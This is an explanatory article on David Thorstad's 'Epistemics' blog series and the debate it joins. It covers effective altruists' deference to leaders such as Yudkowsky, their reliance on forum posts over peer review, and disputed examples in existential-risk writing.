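# David Thorstad's "Epistemics" series: deference, expertise and evidence in effective altruism

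## What is the "Epistemics" series, and what does it object to?

"Epistemics" is a series of posts on the blog Reflective Altruism in which David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises how effective altruists form and spread their beliefs. He began it in April 2023 and reached Part 10 in December 2025. His main complaints are that effective altruists trust their own celebrities too much and outside specialists too little, and that they accept large claims about the future on weak evidence.

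Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do as much good as they can, and then act on the answer. *Community epistemic health*, a topic page on the movement's discussion site, defines it in nearly the same way. According to a review of Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen's anthology *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, the movement began in the 2000s with the charity evaluators GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which focused on helping people alive now.

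Many effective altruists have since moved towards longtermism, the view that in many decisions the best option is the one that is best for the far future. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argues for it by saying that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go. Anyone who accepts this will care a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Longtermists worry most about two suspected sources of this risk, advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

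Nobody disputes that money followed the argument, but the amount is unclear. On the podcast Into AI Safety, in October 2025, Thorstad said that effective altruists and similar movements had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from work such as saving lives at about $5,000 each. The host, Jacob Haimes, included his own tally in the episode. He found that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave about $136 million to AI safety in 2024, roughly half of what it gave to global health and wellbeing, and that all AI safety funding that year came to about $180 million. On those figures, even the low end of Thorstad's range is a little high.

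Much of the movement's debate happens on the EA Forum, a public site where anyone can post and readers vote and comment. The habits Thorstad criticises can be seen on the Forum, and most of his critics answer him there.

### Thorstad and his blog

Thorstad knows the movement first-hand. He studied philosophy and mathematics as an undergraduate at Haverford College, earned a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard, and in 2020 became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which did academic research on how to do the most good. He left for Vanderbilt in the autumn of 2023. He told Into AI Safety that he first worked on longtermism because it was part of the job. While at Oxford he spoke at EA conferences, consulted for Open Philanthropy and won prizes for posts on the Forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker with ties to the movement, later funded his work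 on a paper about "power-seeking theorems", formal results that their defenders take to show that many kinds of artificial agent would seek power.

He also shares more of the movement's philosophy than most of its critics do. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) listed views he accepts or has sympathy for, including consequentialism (whether an act is right depends only on its outcome), totalism (wellbeing adds up across people, so a larger happy population is better) and expected value maximization (the best option is the one whose possible outcomes have the highest total value, after weighting each by its probability). He even has sympathy for fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something enormously good can be better than the certainty of something modestly good.

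People who hold that package usually become longtermists, but Thorstad doubts both longtermism and existential risk pessimism, the claim that humanity now faces very high existential risk. So much of his quarrel with the movement must be about facts, and about whether anyone has supported them well enough. This helps explain why he wrote ten posts on how a community handles evidence. In a comment under the same update, he said that he is not an effective altruist and needs to keep some distance.

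Thorstad (2022), in *New blog*, announced his blog to Forum readers on 20 December 2022. He first called it Ineffective Altruism, but had dropped the name by May 2023 because it hit readers much harder than he intended, misled them about how serious the contents were, and overlapped with online talk he wanted no part of. He says he wants to use academic research to bring about positive change within and around the effective altruism movement. He told Forum readers at the start that he did not want to ridicule the movement or help destroy it, and by his own account most of his readers are effective altruists, often quite involved ones. An account unconnected to him copies his posts to the Forum.

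Thorstad treats the blog as secondary to his academic papers. He describes it as outreach on his Forum profile, and he has said elsewhere that much of his academic work is of significantly higher quality. In the first "Epistemics" post he concedes that the blog is largely unvetted. This is slightly awkward, because he wants the movement to do more vetting, but it is consistent, since he does not ask anyone to treat a blog post as scholarship.

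### The plan of the series

"Epistemics" is the movement's own jargon. Thorstad defines it broadly as the practices that shape knowledge, belief and opinion within a community, including forms of publication, norms of discussion, institutions, attitudes towards authority and ways of reporting uncertainty. Because his subject is a community's practices, he can use a famous person's blunder as evidence only to the extent that those practices produced it or let it pass.

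In Part 1 he introduced three themes and called them previews, not full defences. The first is money. Effective altruists had billions of dollars in pledged funding, down from tens of billions, and Thorstad worried that it buys prestige for favoured topics, draws researchers towards them and tilts published opinion towards what funders already believe. Nobody has to intend the tilt, he adds, since funders naturally reward work that resonates with them. (The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to Thorstad himself, for a paper attacking an argument for AI risk, is a small piece of evidence on the other side.)

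His second theme is how effective altruists publish. Much of their work appears as blog posts, forum discussions, podcasts and foundation reports, with little independent review, and many of the writers are young and have no scholarly record in the subject.

The third is deference and authority. Anyone can post on the Forum, but some people's opinions are far more likely to be read and believed. Thorstad asks whether the movement trusts authority too readily in general, and whether the particular people it trusts have earned that trust. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the best-known figure in the rationalist community, which formed around the forum LessWrong and overlaps with effective altruism. He also asks whether people should promote a leading figure's views when they suspect those views are wrong.

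The posts that followed do not track this plan very closely:

1. 29 April 2023. Thorstad introduces the series and argues that funding, publication habits and deference can each distort what effective altruists believe.
2. 19 May 2023. In Thorstad's *Examples* (2023) the charge is that effective altruists repeat striking examples from text to text and leave out context that would weaken them.
3. 24 June 2023. The subject is the role of peer review in the movement, and Thorstad opens with a passage by critics inside it who call forum posts no substitute for peer-reviewed studies.
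4. Late June or July 2023. Thorstad argues that effective altruists rely less than they once did on cost-effectiveness analysis, an explicit estimate of how much good an intervention does per unit of money.
5. 29 July 2023. He continues the argument by explaining what makes such analysis valuable.
6. 7 October 2023. In Thorstad's *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (2023) he argues that prominent people around the movement make extraordinary claims on thin evidence.
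7. 2024. He takes up the role of legitimate authority within the movement.
8. 2024. He distinguishes two types of decoupling, a rationalist term for judging a claim apart from its context and associations.
9. Between the end of 2024 and December 2025. The subject is ironically authentic speech: irony that lets writers convey politically sensitive views they probably hold while keeping some deniability.
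10. 26 December 2025. In Thorstad's *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025) he argues that longtermists cannot rescue a doubtful claim by giving it a small probability for which they have not argued.

Part 10 appears to be the latest. Thorstad wrote six of the posts in under six months of 2023. He wrote the other four over more than two years, after starting at Vanderbilt and cutting the blog from weekly to fortnightly posting.

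Thorstad has not yet written some of what he promised. Judging by his recap in Part 10, no later post in the series is about how money affects research, the first theme he raised. (A separate series on the blog, on billionaire philanthropy, covers donors' motives, the sources of their wealth and their place in a democracy.) He also ended Part 1 with four questions: whether self-selecting, homogeneous groups that meet online deliberate badly; whether the habit of stating credences, or numerical degrees of belief, makes authors seem more certain than they are and makes everyone's opinions converge; whether the movement's canonical texts deserve their standing; and whether Silicon Valley's tastes for longshots, quantification and technological solutions carry too much weight in fields where they fit poorly.

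None of the four became the subject of a post, though two come up indirectly. In Part 2 Thorstad checks passages from *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's widely read book on existential risk, and in Part 10 he discusses probabilities that people assign without much support. In a Forum comment, he explained that he keeps personal probabilities out of his academic papers because the arguments in them would not justify a particular number, and referees would make him remove it. That is a reason for caution in his own writing, but it falls well short of the case he once proposed to examine, that stating credences harms a whole community. At the end of 2024 he also hoped to write about the declining role of global priorities research in the movement, but by Part 10 he had not done so in this series.

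### Two kinds of deference

Deference is the theme easiest to misread, because "effective altruists defer too much" can mean several things. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtime researcher in the movement, drew the most useful distinction in *Deferring* (2022), almost a year before the series began. He defined deferring as taking on another person's view of a question in place of your own, whether you already had a view or had never worked one out, and he separated two reasons for doing it.

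A person defers epistemically when they think the other person knows better, as most people do with a doctor or a lawyer. For most questions, somebody else would judge better than you if they had the facts you have. So if you want accuracy above everything else, and are willing to find that person and explain the situation, you should defer. A person defers to authority when a formal or social arrangement calls for it. An employee puts up a fire alarm because the boss or the law requires one, and need not have an opinion about it. This kind of deference helps people coordinate. A large software project needs someone to make the final design decisions, even if half the programmers would have chosen differently.

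Problems arise when people confuse the two kinds of deference. An employee can adopt the boss's working assumption for the job and find a year later that they believe it. Someone can adopt a high-status person's opinion to fit in and tell themselves that the person knows more. Cotton-Barratt also worried about long chains of deferral within a group, because nobody can tell how many people reached a view independently and how many picked it up from each other. He wanted people to be open about when they defer and why. He also wanted more open deference to authority in EA, because he thought leaders who cannot ask for it will coordinate people through social pressure to agree, which does more damage to what people believe.

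Thorstad's complaint in Part 1 is mainly about epistemic deference, and it matches the first failure on Cotton-Barratt's list, misidentifying who is an expert. He doesn't object to deference as such, but he wants less of it to go to figures in the movement and more to specialists. He suggests there that readers might owe more deference to traditional scholarship than to untrained authors writing in less reliable formats. In Part 2 he also tells readers to do their own checking. In Part 6 he defends epistemic modesty, the view that people should distrust their own reasoning when experts or the majority disagree. He is arguing against Yudkowsky, who rejects that view and to whom he thinks effective altruists defer.

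How far that advice applies depends on whether a question has specialists. Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring early on when learning a field with more or less agreed measures of progress. He deliberately excludes fields without them, such as cause prioritisation (choosing which problems to work on), where he says he is more confused about what to advise. Emrik, a commenter on the same post, added that academics may have built their expertise around other questions, and that historians, for example, should not be expected to have been working on how human welfare has changed through history. Thorstad's two clearest cases, the history of a weapons treaty in Part 2 and the monetary policy of the Bank of Japan in Part 6, both belong to established disciplines, so his advice is easy to follow there. It is much less clear who should count as a specialist on the chance that AI ends humanity.

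## Do effective altruists trust their own leaders and texts too much?

Sometimes they do, but nobody has shown how often. Thorstad found two claims in leading EA texts that look much worse once someone checks the history. People inside the movement had complained about its habits of deference before he did. Defenders reply that the movement's leaders have earned a good deal of trust, and at least one thinks many effective altruists should defer more.

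In *Epistemics (Part 1)*, Thorstad describes what could happen if the movement trusts its celebrities too much. False or poorly supported claims may go unchallenged, and opinion may converge too early. Authors may also start citing a celebrity's opinion as if it were evidence, so that a reader who follows the citation finds only the opinion. He does not measure how often any of this happens.

Early convergence matters because agreement is weaker evidence when people have copied one another, as this example (not Thorstad's) illustrates. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three people, each right 70% of the time, judge it independently. If all three say it is true, the odds in its favour are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which makes it about 93% likely. But if the second and third people copied the first, the claim is still only 70% likely, because they would have agreed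 whatever the first person said. Anyone who mistakes the three for independent judges will put the chance of error at 7% when it is really 30%.

*Tools for deferring gracefully*, whose writer thinks people have to defer on most questions, warns that deference creates a false impression that a question is settled. *Dangers of deference* adds that the problem gets worse when people defer to whoever already gets the most deference. Some effective altruists admit to copying others' opinions. One wrote on the Forum that all their opinions about which AI safety research agendas are good came from a single circle in Berkeley.

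### Two examples that nobody checked

Thorstad's best evidence is in Part 2 of *Epistemics*, where he traces two examples from text to text. The first concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty whose support unit had four employees and a budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's. Ord makes that comparison in *The Precipice*, and Giving What We Can makes it in nearly the same words, so one probably copied the other or both copied someone else.

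Ord suggests that a small change to the treaty could improve security a lot for its cost. He would raise the budget to $80 million, in line with the Chemical Weapons Convention, hire more staff, and let the treaty body investigate suspected breaches. 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organisation, lists strengthening the treaty as one of three clear actions against biological risks.

Governments have tried and failed for decades to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Thorstad quotes a history of these attempts by Jez Littlewood, a scholar of international affairs. Member states worked on the problem from 1991 to 2001, and then the United States rejected the draft protocol. Another attempt stalled in 2011. In 2016 members could not agree even on a scientific advisory panel and a support unit of five people. Since states could not agree on such small changes, a shortage of willing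 donors is probably not the main obstacle.

Thorstad also explains why states resist inspections. Rich countries fear that inspectors will expose military plans and drug companies' trade secrets, and the United States in particular dislikes treaties that might restrict it. Smaller countries fear that a powerful state will use inspections as a pretext for sanctions or war. They have good reason to, because the United States justified invading Iraq largely by accusing it of stockpiling chemical and biological weapons, and then found no serious evidence of a programme.

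Thorstad says that EA texts make it sound as if the treaty body just needs more money. This is a little unfair to Ord, who also wants powers of investigation and says plainly that the treaty has no effective means of verification. But Ord's call for those powers makes his omission more serious, because governments have fought over them. Thorstad wants readers to raise their estimate of the cost, lower their estimate of the chance of success, and count the political harms that success might bring. He doesn't conclude that the work is worthless.

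(He made a slip of his own here. He first credited the Giving What We Can passage to GiveWell, and the corrected post still seems to credit one of its phrases to 80,000 Hours. Neither error affects the argument.)

The second example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. When writers on biological risk need an example of a capable group that wants to kill everyone, they nearly always choose this one. Thorstad quotes Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who wrote that the cult sought biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction", and Ord, who wrote that it "sought to bring about the destruction of humanity".

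Thorstad contrasts them with a book-length study of the cult by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. According to Lifton, the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, believed that he and a small band of followers would survive Armageddon and build the world's religious future. Asahara planned communes called Lotus Villages, which were meant to save Japan and eventually humankind. A leading doctor in the cult told Asahara in a radio dialogue that its members could rebuild medicine from scratch after a third world war.

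If Lifton is right, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's sentence is false. Ord's is vaguer and could mean the deaths of nearly everyone, but most readers of a book about existential risk will take it to mean extinction. The difference matters to longtermists, who hold that killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone, because survivors can rebuild. Thorstad adds that a pandemic that spares one group is much harder to engineer. Any bunker, island or vaccine that protected the cult would probably be available to other people too.

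In *Epistemics (Part 2)*, a Forum post that shared Thorstad's with the movement, Eevee (2023) replied that a group that means to kill everyone but itself might overshoot and kill itself as well. This is a good answer to Thorstad's point about engineering, because a cult that wrongly expects to survive doesn't need a working plan for surviving. But it doesn't defend the two quoted sentences, which are about what the cult wanted. Eevee conceded this and added that if the only familiar example fails, terrorists who literally want to kill everyone are not a credible existential threat. That conclusion seems too quick, because one bad example removes a reason to believe in such groups but isn't much evidence that none will ever exist.

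The two cases give some support to the charge of too much trust. They show that a mistake or a misleading omission can appear in several prominent texts without anyone stopping it, and that at least some of the writers could easily have known better. They can't show how common this is, because Thorstad picked them for being bad and both come from biosecurity. Someone who checked a random sample of factual claims in *The Precipice* would learn much more.

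### Yudkowsky's record

Thorstad writes in *Epistemics (Part 1)* that Yudkowsky has made bombastic and inaccurate predictions, and has contradicted scholarly consensus because of elementary confusions. Yet people take Yudkowsky seriously when he says that humanity has already lost to AI and should concentrate on dying with dignity. Thorstad gives no examples in that part, but he later examines Yudkowsky's claims about the Bank of Japan.

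The detailed case came from inside the movement, ten months before the series began. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people forming a view of AI risk should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still thought AI risk might deserve more attention than any other existential risk, and he put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage.

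Two of his six examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other four examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself without much computing power. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive when they had large gaps, and that he relied too heavily on "coherence arguments" about advanced AI, which are based on a theorem about rational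 choice. Finally, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of this record.

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. After a long argument in the comments, he also conceded that he had not really weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and role in inventing the subject, so the claim about how much to defer lacked support. He said he might drop the coherence example too. But he stood by the claim that Yudkowsky is biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also rejected the comparison of the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, since few people that age found an organisation because they expect a technology to kill everyone within about a decade.

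Garfinkel also gave a reason to think that people really do defer. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post contained no substantial new arguments, yet it caused a big reaction, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having that effect under another author's name. This is only his impression of how people reacted, but it is better evidence for Thorstad's worry about celebrities than anything in Part 1.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the main reply to Garfinkel's post. He agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that most other people look better only because they never made big claims. He saw deference as mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and thought Yudkowsky had been better at identifying those ideas than almost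 anyone. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker need not be good at estimating probabilities, and that the movement already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed how much can depend on the number. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, the value of preventing an extinction-level pandemic falls by a factor of 10,000, because that work matters only in the one future in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone. If the chance is below 50%, the value falls by less than half. Ngo replied that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky's literal numbers. Suppose the value of an organisation depends on claims that Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely and Ngo thinks are 10% likely. If a grantmaker halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then gives it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure 70%, the result is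 about 20%. That is only twice Ngo's figure, a small difference by the standards of this kind of grantmaking.

Ngo seems right that people should pay attention to Yudkowsky when choosing what to read, and Garfinkel seems right that they should not adopt Yudkowsky's probability estimate when choosing between AI and pandemics. Ngo also counted the movement's large shift toward Yudkowsky's views over a decade as strong evidence for him. That argument is weak, because the shift is strong evidence only if the people who changed their minds judged the arguments for themselves, which is the question in dispute.

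This also partly answers Thorstad's open question of whether people should amplify leading figures they suspect are wrong. Ngo's view gives them a reason to, since an overconfident person can still have important ideas. Garfinkel says that if a leading figure is wrong about doom, this could lead to bad decisions about priorities, frightened members, and a reputation for being irrational or cultish. Someone who promotes the figure's argument can at least say that they doubt the estimate.

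### Should members defer more, or less?

Two weeks before Garfinkel, Joey (2022) argued in *Deference Culture in EA* that the right amount of deference depends on the person and the question. A newcomer with an hour a week does well to give where GiveWell recommends. Someone who has worked in the movement for years, and knows of opportunities the big funders have missed, wastes that knowledge by deferring to them. Joey also separates questions that research can answer, such as how to save the most lives, from questions that depend on values, such as how to trade income against lives. If experienced people keep deferring on everything, few people are left to notice what the movement has missed.

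Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, wrote in the comments that he doubted effective altruists defer more than the graduate or law students he had known. He thought they were only more likely to say when they were deferring. Another commenter, Judith, replied that effective altruists defer a lot by the standards their movement claims to follow, and Kokotajlo agreed.

Stefan Schubert, unlike Joey, thinks many effective altruists defer too little. He believes that people deciding whether to act should give their own beliefs about the effects no more weight than other people's, and that nearly everyone gives their own far too much. He also thinks EA consensus views are unusually well grounded, and that Forum critics should more often ask whether people who have studied an issue for longer have seen something the critics missed. When a commenter asked for examples, he could only describe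 the general pattern, and he admitted that readers who reject his longtermist priorities might not see it.

Emrik, another commenter, found a problem with equal weighting. Suppose, for illustration, that two people start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence move one to 90% and the other to 80%. Splitting the difference gives 85%. But if the evidence is independent, their odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 multiply to 36 to 1, or about 97%. So the more confident person should become even more confident after hearing from the less confident one. As with the three judges, this depends on each person having their own evidence.

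Joey replied to Schubert that experienced people had advised against some of the movement's most valuable projects, such as Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed five months later, and a jury eventually convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud, so the FTX example now supports Schubert.

But Schubert's principle that you should give other people's beliefs as much weight as your own also applies to the billions of people outside the movement, most of whom don't share its unusual views. An economist in the movement took up this problem in a Forum essay. He doesn't discuss the series there, but he thanks Thorstad for looking over the essay as an epistemologist. He had long assumed that on disputed questions effective altruists should defer to each other no more than to anyone else, and he came to think this went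 too far.

He starts from Robert Aumann's theorem that two people cannot knowingly disagree if they began with the same probabilities, update on evidence correctly, and both know all this about each other, know that the other knows it, and so on. Each would treat the other's opinion as evidence until the gap closed. So when a disagreement lasts, a difference in information can't be the whole explanation. People sometimes say they can trust Yudkowsky over Mark Zuckerberg on AI risk because Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments. But Zuckerberg still isn't persuaded even though he can see that Yudkowsky has studied them, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

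An insider may still know how a belief arose when outsiders don't. The essay gives an example in which half the population starts out thinking a claim 1/3 likely and the other half thinks it 1/2 likely. A researcher then studies the claim, with a one in ten chance of finding evidence that justifies raising the probability by 1/6, a one in ten chance of finding evidence that justifies lowering it by 1/6, and an eight in ten chance of learning nothing. The researcher reports a probability of 1/2. Outsiders can't tell whether the researcher started at 1/3 and found supporting evidence or started at 1/2 and learned nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so outsiders who started at 1/3 should raise their own probability by only 1/54. A colleague who also started at 1/3, and knows that the researcher did too, should raise it by the full 1/6.

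So effective altruists may defer to each other on a view that began ordinary and became unusual through research. If the view was unusual from the start, they should move towards what outsiders think. This rule is better than trusting the community in general, and it makes Thorstad's complaint more specific. Members should ask where a leader's opinion came from before they adopt it. But people applying the rule have to judge the history of their own beliefs, and they will be tempted to remember more research than there was. The essay's author accepted similar worries from a commenter, but saw them as problems with applying the rule, not with the rule itself.

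The most enthusiastic defence came in 2026 from a blogger who had started working for the research organisation Forethought. He does not mention the series. He argues that the movement took AI and pandemics seriously when most people did not, and that it rejects convenient falsehoods, such as the scare about how much water AI uses. He also says that he trusts how Ord and MacAskill form their views now that he has met them, and that readers should treat what either man says in a talk as an expert's considered conclusion.

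He is right that the movement saw early how important AI would be. But he chose the successes, just as Garfinkel chose the failures, and being right that AI matters doesn't show that anyone's estimate of the risk is accurate. One commenter on the essay said he was wrong to count the movement's acceptance of longtermism as a sign of good thinking, because longtermism is a commitment about values and events can't vindicate it. The same commenter complained that effective altruists put made-up numbers into simple models and present the frightening result as a forecast. Another objected to his claim that cuts to American foreign aid had vindicated the movement's concern for global health, arguing that critics had long said effective altruists neglect the politics of aid, and that politics destroyed the programmes.

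Thorstad's advice about Ord is hard to reconcile with Part 2. He describes Ord as brilliant and meticulous, and *The Precipice* is a book rather than a passing remark in a talk, yet it contains the line about the beliefs of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Ord is a philosopher, so on this subject a reader would do better to trust Lifton, who wrote a book about it.

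## Should work on AI risk and altruism go through academic review?

More work on AI risk and altruism should go through academic review, especially when it makes claims about subjects that already have specialists. Thorstad complains that effective altruists get things wrong, but his evidence for academic review is mostly about which papers other researchers cite. Studies of whether reviewers catch errors are less encouraging.

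Part 3 of the series is about peer review, in which anonymous specialists vet a manuscript before publication. Thorstad picks out six features of it and finds most of them missing from blog and forum posts, and from the reports that foundations such as Open Philanthropy commission and publish themselves:

| | Academic journal | Blog or forum post | Foundation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Independent scholarly press | Usually a site devoted to the cause | The foundation |
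| Time of review | Before publication | After publication, in comments | Sometimes before publication |
| Reviewers | Specialists with a record in the subject | Anyone | People the foundation picks, some without that record |
| Anonymity | Authors don't know who the reviewers are | Comments are public | Authors usually know who the reviewers are |
| Power | Editors can reject the work or demand changes on reviewers' advice | None | Rarely any |
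| Decision to publish | Open until review ends | Already made | Nearly always already made |

Thorstad cares about who publishes the work because a site devoted to a cause leans towards that cause. Readers can't easily tell whether a post did well because its argument was good or because they already agreed with it. He cares about reviewers' anonymity because a reviewer has good reason to add praise and soften criticism when a foundation pays them well and the author knows their name.

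Thorstad overstates the contrast in places. He writes that authors can't revise a post in response to reviewers, because the comments come after publication. But Forum authors can edit their posts, and he corrected Part 2 after misattributing a passage. Many Forum commenters also use pseudonyms.

Thorstad had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after bad reviews. In a later comment, he added that some of its reviews were unenthusiastic and that the foundation didn't always act on them. Still, readers can take an unenthusiastic review into account if a foundation publishes it. An author whose paper is rejected by a journal can send it to another, whose readers will never see the first reviewers' objections.

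### Do reviewers pick out good work?

Thorstad says that peer review works. His first evidence is a survey of about 3,000 researchers by Mark Ware and Mike Monkman (2008), in which 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary. Ware reports that 89% said it had improved their last paper. This shows that researchers value peer review, but they have built their careers on it, and a survey of Forum users might well find that they value the Forum just as much.

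His second piece of evidence is better. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, even after they controlled for the applicants' records. But Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) found that scores predicted productivity poorly among grants that scored in the best 20%.

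The third is the most relevant because it covers finished papers, including rejected ones. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) followed nearly 30,000 submissions to four economics journals and found that papers that referees recommended more strongly later received more citations.

Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper and found some use for it, but they are a poor guide to whether it is true. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that studies that failed to replicate were cited more than studies that replicated. To test how well reviewers catch errors, Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for a medical journal. The 221 who replied noticed two on average. If each weakness is equally easy to spot and two reviewers work independently, together they will miss about 56% of them (0.75 × 0.75).

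One of Thorstad's own examples, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's sentence about Aum Shinrikyo wanting extinction, also got past the peer reviewers at *Health Security*. The reviewers presumably knew more about biosecurity than about Aum Shinrikyo.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 26% of them. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so choosing at random they would have disagreed on roughly 35%. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

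Levy's *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* discusses a similar finding, that journals often reject papers they have already published when someone resubmits them with cosmetic changes. Levy accepts that what gets published is somewhat arbitrary, but denies that journals therefore do a bad job of selecting excellent papers. This seems right, since a journal with ten excellent submissions and room for three will look arbitrary even if it never prints a bad paper. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later concluded that its reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

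That leaves a decent case for more review, though a weaker one than "the system works", because effective altruists mostly need help weeding out poor work and much of their writing never gets a specialist reader. Thorstad says he spends perhaps four hours on a blog post and four months on a paper. A referee for Part 3 would surely have asked him about NeurIPS. He also says that people who want to understand peer review should stop reading his blog and read the academic literature on it.

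### Critics inside the movement, and the replies

Thorstad opens Part 3 with a quotation from *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words that about ten effective altruists published in January 2023 under the name ConcernedEAs. They complained that the movement treats quick blog posts by prominent members as settled knowledge, sometimes against those members' wishes. They also thought it used experts selectively. They said that effective altruists cite Stuart Russell's credentials when Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, warns that AI is an existential threat, but ignore or mock equally eminent climate scientists who give the same warning about climate change.

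ConcernedEAs asked for less than Thorstad does. They wanted specialists outside the movement to review important work, but would accept "genuinely equivalent processes" in place of journals. They also praised blog posts as a way to open a discussion, and thought the movement did better than academia at letting newcomers join important conversations.

Their critique got a lot of attention, with 270 points and 384 comments according to *Community epistemic health*. The writers said that very prominent members had emailed them and were willing to discuss concrete changes. But one commenter asked for a single good, fundamental critique that the movement had failed to consider properly, and the blogger Ozy thought that ConcernedEAs were overconfident about what the science shows. In *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, a Forum thread from the same week, Jaime Sevilla's proposal for a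 database of outside experts willing to review EA papers and reports got 6 points.

Journals are slow, which is an obvious objection to sending everything through them. The Unjournal, which pays specialists to evaluate research in public, says review in economics takes six months to ten years after a working paper comes out. A paper about what current AI systems can do would be out of date long before review ended. The Unjournal publishes evaluations and ratings together with the authors' responses, so specialists still review the work but can't reject it. Its early funding came through the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, so part of the movement has already paid for something close to what ConcernedEAs wanted.

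A new question may also have no specialists, or none who want to discuss it. One engineering professor in the movement has published dozens of papers on energy, but finds it very hard to publish papers with strange new ideas about AI and global catastrophes. Thorstad has had similar trouble publishing criticism of effective altruism. He says leading journals most often reject these papers because editors or referees think the views he attacks are too poor to deserve comment. An editor at one philosophy of science journal rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems, worrying that a takedown could lend the arguments legitimacy.

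This complicates the argument in Part 3. If a journal won't print a criticism because it considers the target not worth discussing, people who hold the view can't use that journal to find out why they are wrong. A lack of published support for an idea is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, since few people may have been able to publish for or against it.

Defenders of forums can add that forums correct errors in public. In Part 3, for example, Thorstad quotes an anonymous EA Forum post whose writers judged that all the public research by Conjecture, an AI safety company, would not together meet the standard of a workshop paper. Conjecture called the post a hit piece and declined to answer in detail. Nobody could make it do more, whereas a journal editor could at least have refused to publish the research.

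Public correction also depends on who comments and votes. The Forum copy of Part 3 received no comments. As ConcernedEAs pointed out, some established users have 10 or even 16 times the voting power of a newcomer, and the site hides comments whose scores fall too low. So the users most able to hide a criticism are often the most invested in the view it challenges.

The blogger who joined Forethought makes a different defence in *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*. He writes that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* took more than a decade of full-time work, and that many smart people discussed the ideas before they became public. Thorstad had already answered in Part 3 that academics also ask colleagues for comments and present drafts at conferences, but treat this as preparation for review. The best informal readers may be better than the average referee, but the author chooses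 them and can ignore them.

### Money, citations and ways of arguing

Peer review would do little about the effects of money, the first theme of *Epistemics (Part 1)*. Thorstad's examples include research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, $100,000 in prizes for papers at one conference symposium, and well-paid research posts with no teaching that attract scholars who would rather study something else.

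A referee sees one manuscript at a time and can't correct for the papers that nobody had the money to write. In a small field, a paper's funder may also pay its referees. Thorstad gives examples of spending but doesn't measure how much it changed people's conclusions. ConcernedEAs say that senior figures tried to stop Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp from publishing *Democratising Risk*, a paper critical of EA approaches to existential risk, largely because they feared offending funders. If that is right, money can affect academic papers before any referee reads them.

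Referees could do more about citations. Thorstad says EA writers cite less than scholars do and often cite other nonscholarly work, which can make a circle of like-minded authors look like a consensus. He gives no counts, but a specialist referee would probably notice if an author left out most of the relevant literature.

Thorstad's complaint that authors are young and lack credentials seems inconsistent with his praise for double-anonymous review, in which referees judge a paper without knowing who wrote it. Credentials are more useful to readers who can't judge the work themselves, which is true of nearly everyone on most subjects.

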